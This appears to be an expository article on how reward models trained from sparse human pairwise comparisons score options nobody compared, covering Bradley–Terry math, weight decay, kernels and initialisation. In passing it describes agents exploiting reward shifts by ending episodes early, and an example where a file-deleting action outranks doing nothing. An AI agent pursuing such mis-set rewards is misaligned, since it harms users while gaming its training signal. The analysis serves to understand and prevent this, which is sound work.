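# Sparse comparison data and what reward models predict where they have none

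## What comparisons tell a reward model, and what they leave open

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for picking actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A designer can write the reward for chess in one line, but nobody knows how to write one for most of what people want from machines. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a household robot, and point out that even reward formulas that look well defined can lead to behaviour nobody wanted.

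A reward model is a function, nearly always a neural network, that learns from human judgements to assign a number to a state and an action (or, for a chatbot, to a prompt and a response). Most of these judgements are comparisons, which record that somebody preferred one option to another. Comparisons are few because people's time is expensive, but the model returns a number for every one of the very many things an agent might do. It takes both mathematics and experiments to work out what those numbers are where no comparison bears on them, and whether a designer can keep them harmless.

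### From a choice between two clips to a loss

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a set-up that much later work builds on. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari players without showing them the task's own reward. They cut the agent's behaviour into segments, which are short runs of observations and actions, and showed a person two of them as video clips of one to two seconds. The person picked the better clip, called a tie, or said the two couldn't be compared, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. The researchers used 700 human queries for a robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily.

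To turn choices into rewards, they assumed that a segment's appeal depends on the sum of the predicted rewards along it. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ over the steps of segment $A$, where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ what it does. Then the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

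This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank things by paired comparison. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. If two options have equal sums, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher option a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the recorded choices. For a clear choice the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the predicted reward of the preferred option minus that of the rejected one. The loss is about 0.69 at a margin of zero and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. A tie gives each option a weight of one half. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 5% and 95%. With or without that correction, the loss depends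 on the rewards only through the difference between the two options' summed rewards.

The scheme carries over to language models with hardly a change. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave people a Reddit post and two summaries of it and asked for the better one. The reward model scores a whole summary at once, so the sum over steps disappears. With $x$ for the prompt (here the post), $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is the average over the data of

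$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

The reward model started as a language model already fine-tuned on summaries, with a new output layer whose weights were set at random. So before it was trained on any comparisons, it already gave every summary a score that nobody had chosen.

### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

Adding any constant $c$ to every reward leaves predicted preferences between segments of equal length unchanged. If both segments have $k$ steps, both sums rise by $kc$ and their difference stays the same. Comparisons of equal-length segments therefore fit $\hat r$ and $\hat r + c$ equally well. If the segments differ in length, the difference changes by $c$ times the gap in length, so comparisons carry some information about $c$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons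 determine the Bradley–Terry score only up to a constant shift.

For language models, people nearly always compare two responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant that may differ from one prompt to the next. Zhao (2026) proves this in one line in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. The proof replaces $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c$ is any function of the prompt, and $c(x)$ cancels in every difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. So if the answer to a tax question scores 2 and a requested poem scores −1, the comparisons do not show that the tax answer is better.

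Strictly speaking, the Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale of a comparison-trained model's rewards, because doubling all rewards makes every predicted preference more confident. But if people judge each pair only once and the model already ranks every pair correctly, doubling the rewards always lowers the loss further. The scale then depends on when training stops and what penalises large values, so for practical purposes it is reasonable to call it arbitrary, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) do in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

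A reward shift that changes no prediction can still change what an agent does. It mostly doesn't matter for a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, because every response to the prompt gains the same amount and their order stays the same. It matters a good deal when the agent can end the episode, since adding 1 to the reward of every step gives the agent a reason to stay alive, and subtracting 1 may make it best to quit at once. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) notes that a reward shift changes the optimal policy once there are true terminal states, and Kaufmann and colleagues list agents that left a game early to escape negative rewards among the known failures of reward design. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks because an early ending gives away information about the goal, but the change also kept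 the agent from exploiting a shift.

### The comparison graph

Comparison data form a graph, with a node for every option and an edge between any two options that someone has compared. In this comparison graph, a connected group is a set of options linked to one another by chains of comparisons. If people compared A with B and B with C, the data also bear on the difference in reward between A and C, because it is the sum of the two differences along the chain. The data don't determine the difference between options in separate groups, because one can add 5 to all the rewards in only one group without changing the loss. Each group therefore has its own free constant, and an option that nobody compared is a group of one.

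If a small environment has 10,000 state-action pairs, a reward table with a separate entry for each, and 200 comparisons between single pairs, most of the table is left undetermined. Each comparison can join at most two groups of pairs into one, so at least 9,800 groups remain, each with its own free constant. One of these constants is the harmless common shift, and the other 9,799 are real differences in reward that the data don't determine. If each reward can take only ten levels and the 200 comparisons involve 400 different pairs, the other 9,600 pairs can take any levels. For each way of fitting the 400 compared pairs, there are therefore $10^{9600}$ tables with exactly the same loss. Concentrating the comparisons on fewer pairs leaves more groups. With 200 comparisons among just 21 pairs, the differences among those 21 are very well constrained, but 9,980 groups remain.

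Comparing longer segments covers more state-action pairs but doesn't add constraints. With clips of 25 steps, the length that Ibarz and colleagues used, 200 comparisons could cover all 10,000 state-action pairs once each. But each comparison constrains only the difference between two sums of 25 rewards, so the data determine at most 200 combinations of the 10,000 unknown rewards. The reward predicted for a state-action pair can be mostly guesswork even if a person judged a clip containing it, because they judged the clip as a whole.

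Comparison data is as sparse in real experiments as in this toy one. Christiano and colleagues gave feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. In the largest labeling schedule Ibarz and colleagues used, 6,800 labels covered at most 340,000 steps of play, equal to about 0.7% of the 50 million steps their agents took.

### Ways of lacking support

An option can lack support because the agent has never produced it and no dataset contains it. For language models, this is true of nearly every possible response, and an optimiser may well reach some of these responses later.

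Much more often, the agent has produced an option but nobody has compared it. This is true of the other 99% of play in the Atari and robotics experiments, and of many responses in the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, and that the reinforcement learning stage then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A designer who has saved the uncompared behaviour can look at the scores the reward model gives it, or use it in training in some other way, which is impossible with behaviour the agent has not yet produced.

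Other options have been compared, but only within a group that has no link to the rest. InstructGPT's data are made of such groups. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons, but no comparison links responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes as typical a sparser case, in which each response is compared with exactly one other, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons and $N/2$ separate pairs. The paper contrasts this with the public arenas that rank chatbots, where 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. One reason is that random pairings typically leave some options with no comparisons until there are about $\tfrac{1}{2} N \ln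 N$ pairings, or some 46,000 for 10,000 options.

Sun and colleagues argue that people should sometimes compare responses to different prompts. This would supply the missing links between prompts, but annotators would have to decide whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another, and it isn't clear how consistent those judgements would be.

Pukdee and colleagues measure how connected the comparisons are. For a table of scores, their measure is the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix (the Laplacian) built from the edges. The value is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected, and small when only a few edges connect its parts. Their bound on the error of the learned margins has this value in the denominator, so it gives no guarantee when the value is zero. For other kinds of model, they take two candidate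 reward functions and divide how much their margins differ on the compared pairs by how much the functions differ on the test responses. The measure is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of functions, and it is zero if two functions agree on every comparison but disagree on the test responses. They count disagreement only within a context, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt does not affect the measure. In synthetic trials with 16 items and a two-layer network, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. The measure can also be computed on real preference datasets.

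A neural reward model can still score an isolated option. A table that stores a separate score for each option has no basis for scoring it beyond the number its cell started with. That is why, as Sun and colleagues stress, reward models for language work from features of the text, typically an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises it), and two responses with similar features get similar scores whether or not a chain of comparisons connects them. Where comparisons are missing, the scores depend on the network, its starting point and how it was regularised, as well as on the human choices.

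### What "neutral" can mean

A designer who cannot get evidence about an option would at least want its score to be neutral, so that it neither attracts nor repels the policy. Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale, so designers have to define neutral themselves, and they have done so in several ways. One is to use the score the model gave before training. With zero initialisation, the model starts at zero on every input, so an input that training never affects stays at zero. Another is to use the average score over the training data, which makes a neutral option look about as good as a typical judged clip. Some developers instead set the level after training, for instance by making human-written text average zero.

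Centering a reward model's scores on human demonstrations can give a response far from its data a high or low reward for reasons unrelated to the response's quality. Suppose a model started at zero and still gives zero to such a response, while the demonstrations average 2.3 on its raw scale. If a developer subtracts 2.3 from every score so that the demonstrations average zero, the response drops to −2.3 and looks clearly worse than human work. If the demonstrations had averaged −1, the same step would have raised the response to +1, above the average demonstration. Both shifts fit the comparisons equally well, so the response looks attractive or unattractive only because of where the demonstrations fell on the raw scale.

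In practice, researchers have mostly set the level of the rewards after fitting the reward model. Christiano and colleagues normalised rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, explaining that their learning problem leaves the position of the rewards underdetermined. Every 100,000 agent steps, Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their model to mean zero and standard deviation 0.05 over the annotation buffer, the store of clips that annotators had judged. They chose 0.05 by experiment, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. If the raw scores in the buffer have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a raw score $r$ becomes $0.05\,(r - m)/s$. An input on which the raw model returns zero therefore gets a reward of $-0.05\,m/s$, which can change each time the buffer grows. *Dream2Reward* (2026), a robotics paper whose reward model learns from demonstrations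 rather than comparisons, estimates the mean and standard deviation once, before policy learning starts, and then freezes them so that the same behaviour keeps the same reward throughout.

OpenAI's language-model papers used human-written text to set the zero point of the reward scale. At the end of training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the reference summaries in the dataset averaged zero. For InstructGPT, the developers added a bias that gave the labelers' demonstrations a mean score of zero, because shifting the rewards does not change the loss. A single bias can only set the average over all prompts, so it does not correct the separate constant that training leaves for each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the comparisons as rankings of model outputs, and the demonstrations as texts that labelers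 wrote for a different stage. If so, the zero point depends partly on the reward model's scores for a kind of text it had not been trained to compare.

Current recipes tend to centre each prompt separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) subtracts, for every prompt, the mean reward of responses sampled from the policy under training. This removes $c(x)$ and means that a response scores zero when it is as good as the policy's current average. As an implementation, the guide cites a setting in TRL, a software library for this kind of training, which adds a penalty on non-zero mean rewards to the reward model's loss. The penalty works differently, because subtraction corrects the scores after the reward model has learned them, whereas the penalty affects the parameters during learning and so may change the scores of other inputs too. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*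 (2025), another robotics paper, uses a similar subtraction across a batch of attempts, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. This cancels any constant that the whole batch shares, so the reward model's own zero has no effect.

A reward model's starting value might be enough to define neutral, without any of the many conventions in use. The proposal is to start the model at zero on every input and apply weight decay, which shrinks its parameters slightly towards zero at each training step. (Christiano and colleagues already used a similar penalty against overfitting.) Comparisons would then raise or lower the predicted rewards of the options compared, nothing would push the other predictions away from zero, and weight decay would pull back any that drifted. The claim to test is that this combination keeps unsupported predictions near neutral, meaning the model's starting value.

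## Zero start and weight decay in tables and linear models

The claim is exactly true for a reward table, and the proof takes a few lines. The claim fails when options share parameters, because training on a comparison between two options then changes the scores of options that nobody compared. Linear models are the simplest models with shared parameters, and one can calculate these changes by hand.

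### One reward per option

Let $r_i$ be the table's entry for option $i$, and let $L$ be the Bradley–Terry loss summed over all comparisons. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ updates every entry by

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} + \lambda r_i\right).$$

This is the same update that gradient descent would make on $L$ plus the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$.

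Suppose a person prefers A to B, so the margin is $m = r_A - r_B$. The derivative of the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$ with respect to $r_A$, $+\sigma(-m)$ with respect to $r_B$, and zero with respect to every other entry. A step on this comparison therefore raises A's reward by $\eta\,\sigma(-m)$ and lowers B's by the same amount. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the model's probability for the opposite judgement, so the steps shrink as the model's probability for the person's judgement rises.

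If no comparison includes C, its entry does not appear in $L$, and only weight decay acts on it. After $t$ steps,

$$r_C(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\, r_C(0).$$

If C's entry starts at zero, it stays at zero for any $\lambda$, even $\lambda = 0$. Zero initialisation is therefore enough to keep a table's unsupported predictions neutral. Decay affects C only if its entry starts at a nonzero value. With $\eta = \lambda = 0.1$, that value shrinks by 1% per step and halves about every 69 steps.

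### What decay does for compared options

Weight decay does have a use for the options people compared. Take a table with three options, where A beat B once and nobody compared C. The penalised loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(r_A^2 + r_B^2 + r_C^2\right).$$

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives $\lambda r_A = \sigma(-m)$, $\lambda r_B = -\sigma(-m)$ and $\lambda r_C = 0$. So $r_C = 0$ and $r_B = -r_A$, and A's reward solves $\lambda r_A = \sigma(-2r_A)$. For $\lambda = 0.1$ the solution is about 1.06. The table scores A at +1.06, B at −1.06 and C at 0, and predicts that a person would choose A over B about 89% of the time. (If a designer averages the loss over $n$ comparisons instead of summing it, the same $\lambda$ pulls $n$ times as hard.)

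Without the penalty, the loss has no minimum, because a larger margin always lowers it. Gradient descent from zero with $\eta = 0.1$ takes A's reward to about 3.8 after 10,000 steps and about 5.0 after 100,000, and it keeps growing, while C's reward stays at zero.

This happens whenever the labels are perfectly separable, meaning that some assignment of rewards ranks every comparison correctly. More generally, the comparisons form a network with an arrow from each winner to its loser. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) explains that the best-fitting scores diverge unless this network is strongly connected, which means that a path of arrows leads from every option to every other. One labeler's ranking of several responses never meets this condition, because no arrow leads out of the worst response. Comparisons from people who disagree can meet it. If people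 chose A over B three times and B over A once, the best-fitting margin without a penalty is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

### Each connected group has its own zero

In the example, C's reward was zero, and so was the average of A's and B's rewards. The average is zero for every connected group in a table whose rewards start at zero. Each comparison adds $\eta\,\sigma(-m)$ to one member of a group and subtracts the same amount from another, so the data never change the group's total. Weight decay multiplies the total by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so a total that starts at zero stays at zero throughout training.

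With a squared penalty, the scores in each group also sum to zero at the optimum, whatever their starting values. At the optimum, $\partial L/\partial r_i + \lambda r_i = 0$ for every option. Within a group the data derivatives cancel in pairs, so summing over the group leaves $\lambda \sum_i r_i = 0$. *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) points out that adding a penalty of this general kind, in the form of a prior, fixes the overall level of the scores, so they do not need to be normalised afterwards. In a table with many groups, a squared penalty fixes the level of each group separately, without any evidence about how the groups compare.

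This can rank harmful behaviour above harmless behaviour. Suppose an agent can delete a user's files, delete the files and all the backups, or do nothing. Annotators compare only the first two options, and they sensibly prefer the first. With $\lambda = 0.1$, deleting only the files scores about +1.06, while doing nothing keeps a neutral score of 0 because nobody compared it. Deleting the files therefore ranks above doing nothing, even though the scores are consistent with every judgement the annotators made.

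The opposite mistake happens just as easily. If annotators compare two excellent answers only with each other, the worse one scores about −1.06 and falls below an unseen answer that may be gibberish. In a dataset made entirely of separate pairs, which Sun and colleagues describe as typical for language models, every winner would score +1.06 and every loser −1.06, so the table would only repeat the labels.

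Adding one more comparison helps only partly. Suppose an annotator also prefers asking the user for permission to deleting the files. The three options now form a chain, and their penalised scores are about +1.63 for asking, 0 for deleting the files and −1.63 for deleting the backups too. Deleting the files now scores the same as doing nothing, rather than higher. For it to score clearly below an unseen harmless option, the annotators would need to compare it with more options that they prefer.

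In a table, a compared option's zero is therefore the average of its connected group, while an uncompared option's zero is just the starting value. Treating the two zeros as the same level assumes that every compared group is, on average, as good as the uncompared options. That assumption is doubtful when annotators concentrate on bad behaviour, as they might in safety work.

### Shared weights in a linear model

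Reward models for text work from features instead of a table. In the linear version, which Sun and colleagues trace back to a paper by Springall in 1973, the reward is $r(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature list and $w$ a list of weights. Fitting it to comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on differences in features. A step on a comparison, with $x_+$ for the preferred option and $x_-$ for the rejected one, changes the weights by

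$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w + \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\phi(x_+) - \phi(x_-)\big].$$

A feature that takes the same value in both options gets no update. This includes a constant bias term and, if people compare only responses to the same prompt, every feature that describes only the prompt. *ENCORE* (2025) applies the same derivative to safety reward models that combine scores for separate rules, where each rule has its own weight. If the derivative for a rule stays near zero, its weight stays near its initial value. The paper concludes that such rules end up with almost no weight, which is true only if the initial weight was close to zero or decay had time to shrink it.

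If $w$ starts at zero, it is always a weighted sum of the feature differences between compared options, because each step adds a multiple of one such difference and decay only rescales the total. An unsupported input whose features are orthogonal to all of these differences keeps a score of exactly zero. Any other unsupported input scores zero only if its features happen to be orthogonal to the particular $w$ that training reached. A table is the special case in which every option has its own feature, so an uncompared option's features are orthogonal to all of the differences.

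A small example shows how badly this can go. We describe each answer to a question by two features, its correctness (1 or 0) and the number of sources it cites. Answer A is correct and cites one source, so $\phi(A) = (1,1)$. Answer B is wrong and cites none, so $\phi(B) = (0,0)$. A person prefers A. Nobody has seen answer C, which is wrong and cites five sources, so $\phi(C) = (0,5)$.

The feature difference between A and B is $(1,1)$, so the two weights stay equal, with common value $c$. The margin is $2c$, and setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives $\lambda c = \sigma(-2c)$, the same equation as in the table. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are about $(1.06, 1.06)$. A, the only answer anyone approved, scores about 2.1, and B scores 0. C, the unseen wrong answer, scores highest, at about 5.3.

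The comparison left open why the person preferred A. Weights of $(2.13, 0)$ would give the same margin and would put C at zero. Weights of $(3.13, -1)$ would also give the same margin, with C at −5. The squared penalty chooses between these by size, and it prefers to split the credit evenly because two medium weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. (Contrastive preference learning, which trains a policy directly from comparisons, has to deal with the same kind of undetermined direction.)

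C's score is two and a half times A's at every strength of decay and every step of training, because the two weights always stay equal, so more weight decay does not fix the ranking. With $\lambda = 1$, A scores about 0.67 and C about 1.69. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they score about 3.9 and 9.8. Decay does stop both scores from growing without limit. With no decay and $\eta = 0.1$, C would reach about 19 after 10,000 steps.

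The units of the features matter more than the decay does here. If the designer counts sources in tens, A becomes $(1, 0.1)$ and C becomes $(0, 0.5)$. With the same comparison and the same $\lambda$, A now scores about 1.64 and C about 0.08, so changing the units alone makes C's unsupported score almost neutral.

The scores in a connected group average zero in a table, but not necessarily in a linear model, where the average depends on the features. In the example, A and B score 2.1 and 0, which average 1.05.

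### How often the features are orthogonal

With few comparisons and many features, the span covers little of the feature space. If 200 comparisons produce 200 independent differences among 4,096 features, a randomly chosen direction has on average about 5% of its squared length inside the span. Unseen inputs with random features would therefore mostly score near zero. But in real text, similar qualities such as length or politeness recur across prompts, and a reward model is useful because what it learns about them carries over.

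With enough comparisons, the span fills the whole space and no input is guaranteed a reward of zero. Pukdee and colleagues' measure of connectivity shows whether this has happened, because in a linear model it is zero if some direction matters for the test but never varies within a training pair. They trained linear reward models on embeddings from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct language model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. Connectivity was tiny but above zero for all four, between about 0.00009 and 0.0015. The comparisons therefore constrained every direction, though some only very weakly. The dataset with the highest connectivity gave 78% accuracy on the common test set, and another with lower connectivity but larger margins gave 82%.

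Weight decay has the most influence in directions that the data constrain weakly. For linear regression with squared error, the standard penalised solution multiplies the unpenalised coefficient along each principal direction of the data by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ measures how much the data vary in that direction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a direction with $s = 10$ keeps 99% of its coefficient and one with $s = 0.01$ keeps 9%. Comparison losses behave similarly near their optimum, although $s$ then also depends on the margins. The best argument for weight decay is that it suppresses directions more when there is less evidence for them. However, it shrinks weights rather than predictions, so an input with a large enough feature value can still get a large reward from a small weight.

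Starting the weights at zero and applying a very small penalty can lead to the same solution. Zhao proves that, for a linear model with more weights than data points, gradient descent from zero, in the limit of small steps, finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. A squared penalty gives the same solution as its strength goes to zero. The result depends on how the model stores its weights. In Zhao's example, any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fit the data. Training the weights directly from zero gives $(0.2, 0.4)$. Storing each weight as the square of another number, and starting those numbers very close to zero, gives approximately $(0, 0.5)$. An unseen input with features $(5, 0)$ would score 1 under the first solution and about 0 under the second.

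### The tangent kernel

The same calculation extends to any model that gradient descent trains, including a neural network. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\nabla_\theta r(x)$ the list of derivatives that says how the reward at $x$ responds to a small change in each of them. The tangent kernel is the inner product of these lists at two inputs,

$$K(z, x) = \nabla_\theta r(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta r(x).$$

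It is large when a parameter change that raises the reward at $x$ also raises the reward at $z$. A step on one comparison moves the parameters by $\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,[\nabla_\theta r(x_+) - \nabla_\theta r(x_-)]$. To find the effect on any input $z$, take the inner product of that movement with $\nabla_\theta r(z)$:

$$\Delta r(z) \approx \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[K(z, x_+) - K(z, x_-)\big].$$

The formula omits weight decay, which adds a separate change. It is exact for tables and linear models, and accurate for a small enough step on a network, whose kernel changes during training. In a table, $K(z,x)$ is 1 if the two options are the same and 0 otherwise, so the predicted reward of an uncompared option does not change. In a linear model, $K(z,x) = \phi(z)\cdot\phi(x)$. In the two-feature example, $K(C,A) = 5$, $K(C,B) = 0$ and $K(A,A) = 2$, so every step changes C's predicted reward two and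 a half times as much as A's.

Training does not change the prediction for an option without comparison data if that option has the same kernel value with the preferred and rejected options in each comparison. These values need not be zero, because only their difference affects the prediction. Far from the data, training changes predictions less if this difference shrinks with distance and more if it grows.

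Suppose each option is a point on a line, and a person prefers the option at 1 to the option at 0. One model has the fading kernel $K(z,x) = e^{-(z-x)^2/2}$, and another has the linear kernel $K(z,x) = zx$. Both start at zero and have a squared penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ on the weights of the kernel's features. These are their rewards at the optimum.

| Option's position | 0 (rejected) | 1 (preferred) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
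|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading kernel | −0.74 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Linear kernel | 0.00 | 1.63 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 8.17 |

With the fading kernel, the reward returns to zero by position 5, roughly as claimed. With the linear kernel, it keeps rising with distance, and the growth of networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) far from their data has a similar effect. But the fading kernel can still give an unsupported option a high reward. The unseen option at position 2 scores 0.88, more than the option the person chose. It is close enough to the preferred option to share in the increase, and it is farther from the rejected one, so the decrease affects it less. A fading kernel guarantees rewards near zero only far from the data, so an agent that searches near the data can still find options that score too high.

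Two reward models can have different kernels even when they share a network, a dataset and a loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model applies a linear output layer to the network's hidden representation of the prompt and response. If only that layer is trained, a comparison moves its weights along the difference between the two hidden representations, as in the linear case. An implicit reward model uses the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the current model and its probability under a reference model. The reference is normally the starting model, so implicit rewards begin at exactly zero for every response.

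In their analysis, Razin and colleagues found that updates to an explicit model spread mainly through similarity of hidden representations, whereas updates to an implicit one depend more on the particular tokens (words and word pieces) in each response. Raising the implicit reward of one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit models ranked responses more accurately than implicit ones when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, which were outside the training domain, implicit models did about as well or better. These results show that the way a model computes reward from its parameters affects what it learns from a comparison about other inputs, but they don't show how close either kind of model stayed to zero, because the experiments measured accuracy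 in ranking pairs.

### Weight decay as a prior belief

Weight decay also has a meaning in probability theory. Suppose that before seeing any comparisons a statistician believes each reward in the table follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of rewards given the judgements is proportional to

$$\prod_{\text{comparisons}} \sigma(m)\;\times\;\prod_i e^{-\lambda r_i^2/2}.$$

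The negative logarithm of this product is the Bradley–Terry loss plus the squared penalty, so minimising the penalised loss finds the most probable rewards under a zero-mean Gaussian prior. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the prior has variance 10, or a standard deviation of about 3.2. The penalty vanishes as the variance grows, and *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (2020) identifies this flat limit as the Haldane prior.

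*Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) tested several priors for ranking sports teams against criteria including giving the same results when teams swap labels and when a team drops out. Independent Gaussian priors on the teams' scores met the criteria. For a reward table, independence means that adding an option nobody has compared does not change the other rewards.

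Another prior that passed acts as if every team had played extra games against an imaginary opponent with a score of zero, winning half of them. If each option gets one such win and one such loss, an uncompared option has an even record and scores zero. In the three-option example, A and B would score about ±0.53. *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (2017) calculates that this prior has a variance of about 3.3, which corresponds to a Gaussian penalty with $\lambda$ around 0.3. The $\lambda = 0.1$ used in the examples therefore expresses a weaker belief that rewards lie near zero.

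On the Bayesian reading, we can infer little about an option's true reward from a neutral score alone. In the table, no data bear on C, so the statistician's belief about it after training is the same as before, with mean zero and standard deviation 3.2. That belief leaves about a 38% chance that C's true reward is below −1. A reward model that outputs only the most probable value returns 0 for C, and would return the same for an option that hundreds of comparisons had placed exactly in the middle of its group.

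*Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* warns that the most probable value depends on the parameters used in the maximisation, so the same prior can give a different answer with exponentials of the scores than with the scores themselves. Weight decay implies a prior on the parameters. The parameters must themselves be the rewards, as they are in a table, for this to be a belief that each reward is near zero.

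The counterpart for kernel models is a Gaussian process, a prior over whole functions. It specifies a mean for the reward at every input, here zero, and a covariance between the rewards at any two inputs. If the covariance fades with distance, comparisons carry no information about a distant input. The uncertainty there returns to its original size, and the prediction returns to the prior mean, which is zero only because the designer chose that value.

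A linear model with the same prior on its weights has a different prior over rewards. If each weight has variance $1/\lambda$, the reward at $x$ has variance $|\phi(x)|^2/\lambda$, which grows with the size of the feature vector. In the example with cited sources, the prior standard deviation is about 4.5 for A and 15.8 for C. After the one comparison, a standard Gaussian approximation around the optimum gives A a reward of 2.1 with a standard deviation of 2.6, and C a reward of 5.3 with a standard deviation of 13. The statistician would see from the standard deviation that C's high score is mostly guesswork, but an agent trained on the reward model receives only the score.

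## Starting a neural reward model at zero

A designer can start a reward table at zero by filling it with zeros, but a neural network's initial scores depend on its weights, which designers normally draw at random. A network that starts with every weight at zero never learns anything. Several other starts give every input a score of zero, or give all inputs nearly the same score, and still let the network learn. However, the first training step from any of these starts can change the scores of inputs that nobody compared.

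### Why random weights give uneven scores

Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units. Its reward for an input $x$ is

$$r(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\mathrm{relu}(w_j\cdot x + b_j) + c, \qquad \mathrm{relu}(u) = \max(u, 0).$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and bias of hidden unit $j$, $a_j$ is its output weight, and $c$ is the output bias. Standard methods such as Xavier and Kaiming initialisation draw the weights from a distribution centred on zero, with a spread that depends on the size of each layer. The initial reward averaged over all draws is zero at every input, but a designer trains only one draw. Suppose the hidden weights have variance $2/d$ for $d$ input features, the output weights have variance $1/n$, and the biases are zero. The initial reward at $x$ then has a standard deviation of $|x|/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 1 if the features are about 1 in size.

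The initial rewards of nearby inputs are similar. In a wide network of this kind, the correlation between the rewards of two inputs separated by an angle $\theta$ is $[\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta]/\pi$, which is 0.88 at 30°, 0.32 at 90° and zero at 180°. The initial function therefore has broad regions of high and low reward, whose locations depend on the random seed (the number that fixes the draws).

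Small differences in initial reward can add up, because the Bradley–Terry model sums rewards along a clip. If the initial rewards of two states differ by 0.1, then two 50-step clips, each spent entirely in one of those states, differ by 5. Before training on any comparisons, the model therefore assigns a probability of more than 99% to the higher-reward clip being preferred.

In *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) mapped initial rewards on square grids of 7×7 and 15×15 cells. The agent started in the top left corner and moved one cell at a time. The target was the bottom right corner, and a simulated human judged pairs of paths by their distance from it. The agent learned with PEBBLE, which lets it explore before it has any reward and rescores its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE ran on top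 of DQN, a standard method for learning the value of each action.

The initial rewards were "patchy", with peaks in a few cells and lower values around them, and the positions of the peaks depended on the seed. The agent did much better when the seed happened to put high rewards near the goal, although the paper gives no figures for this. The initial rewards also steer the agent's early behaviour, which supplies the clips for the first comparisons, and Verma and Kambhampati found that many early queries showed two nearly identical paths. They accept the usual defence that random rewards can make the agent explore, but argue that an even start does this better.

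### Why setting every weight to zero fails

The gradients of the one-hidden-layer network show what goes wrong. Write $\mathbb{1}_j$ for 1 if hidden unit $j$ is active and 0 if it is not. Then

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a_j} = \mathrm{relu}(w_j\cdot x + b_j), \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial w_j} = a_j\,\mathbb{1}_j\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial b_j} = a_j\,\mathbb{1}_j, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial c} = 1.$$

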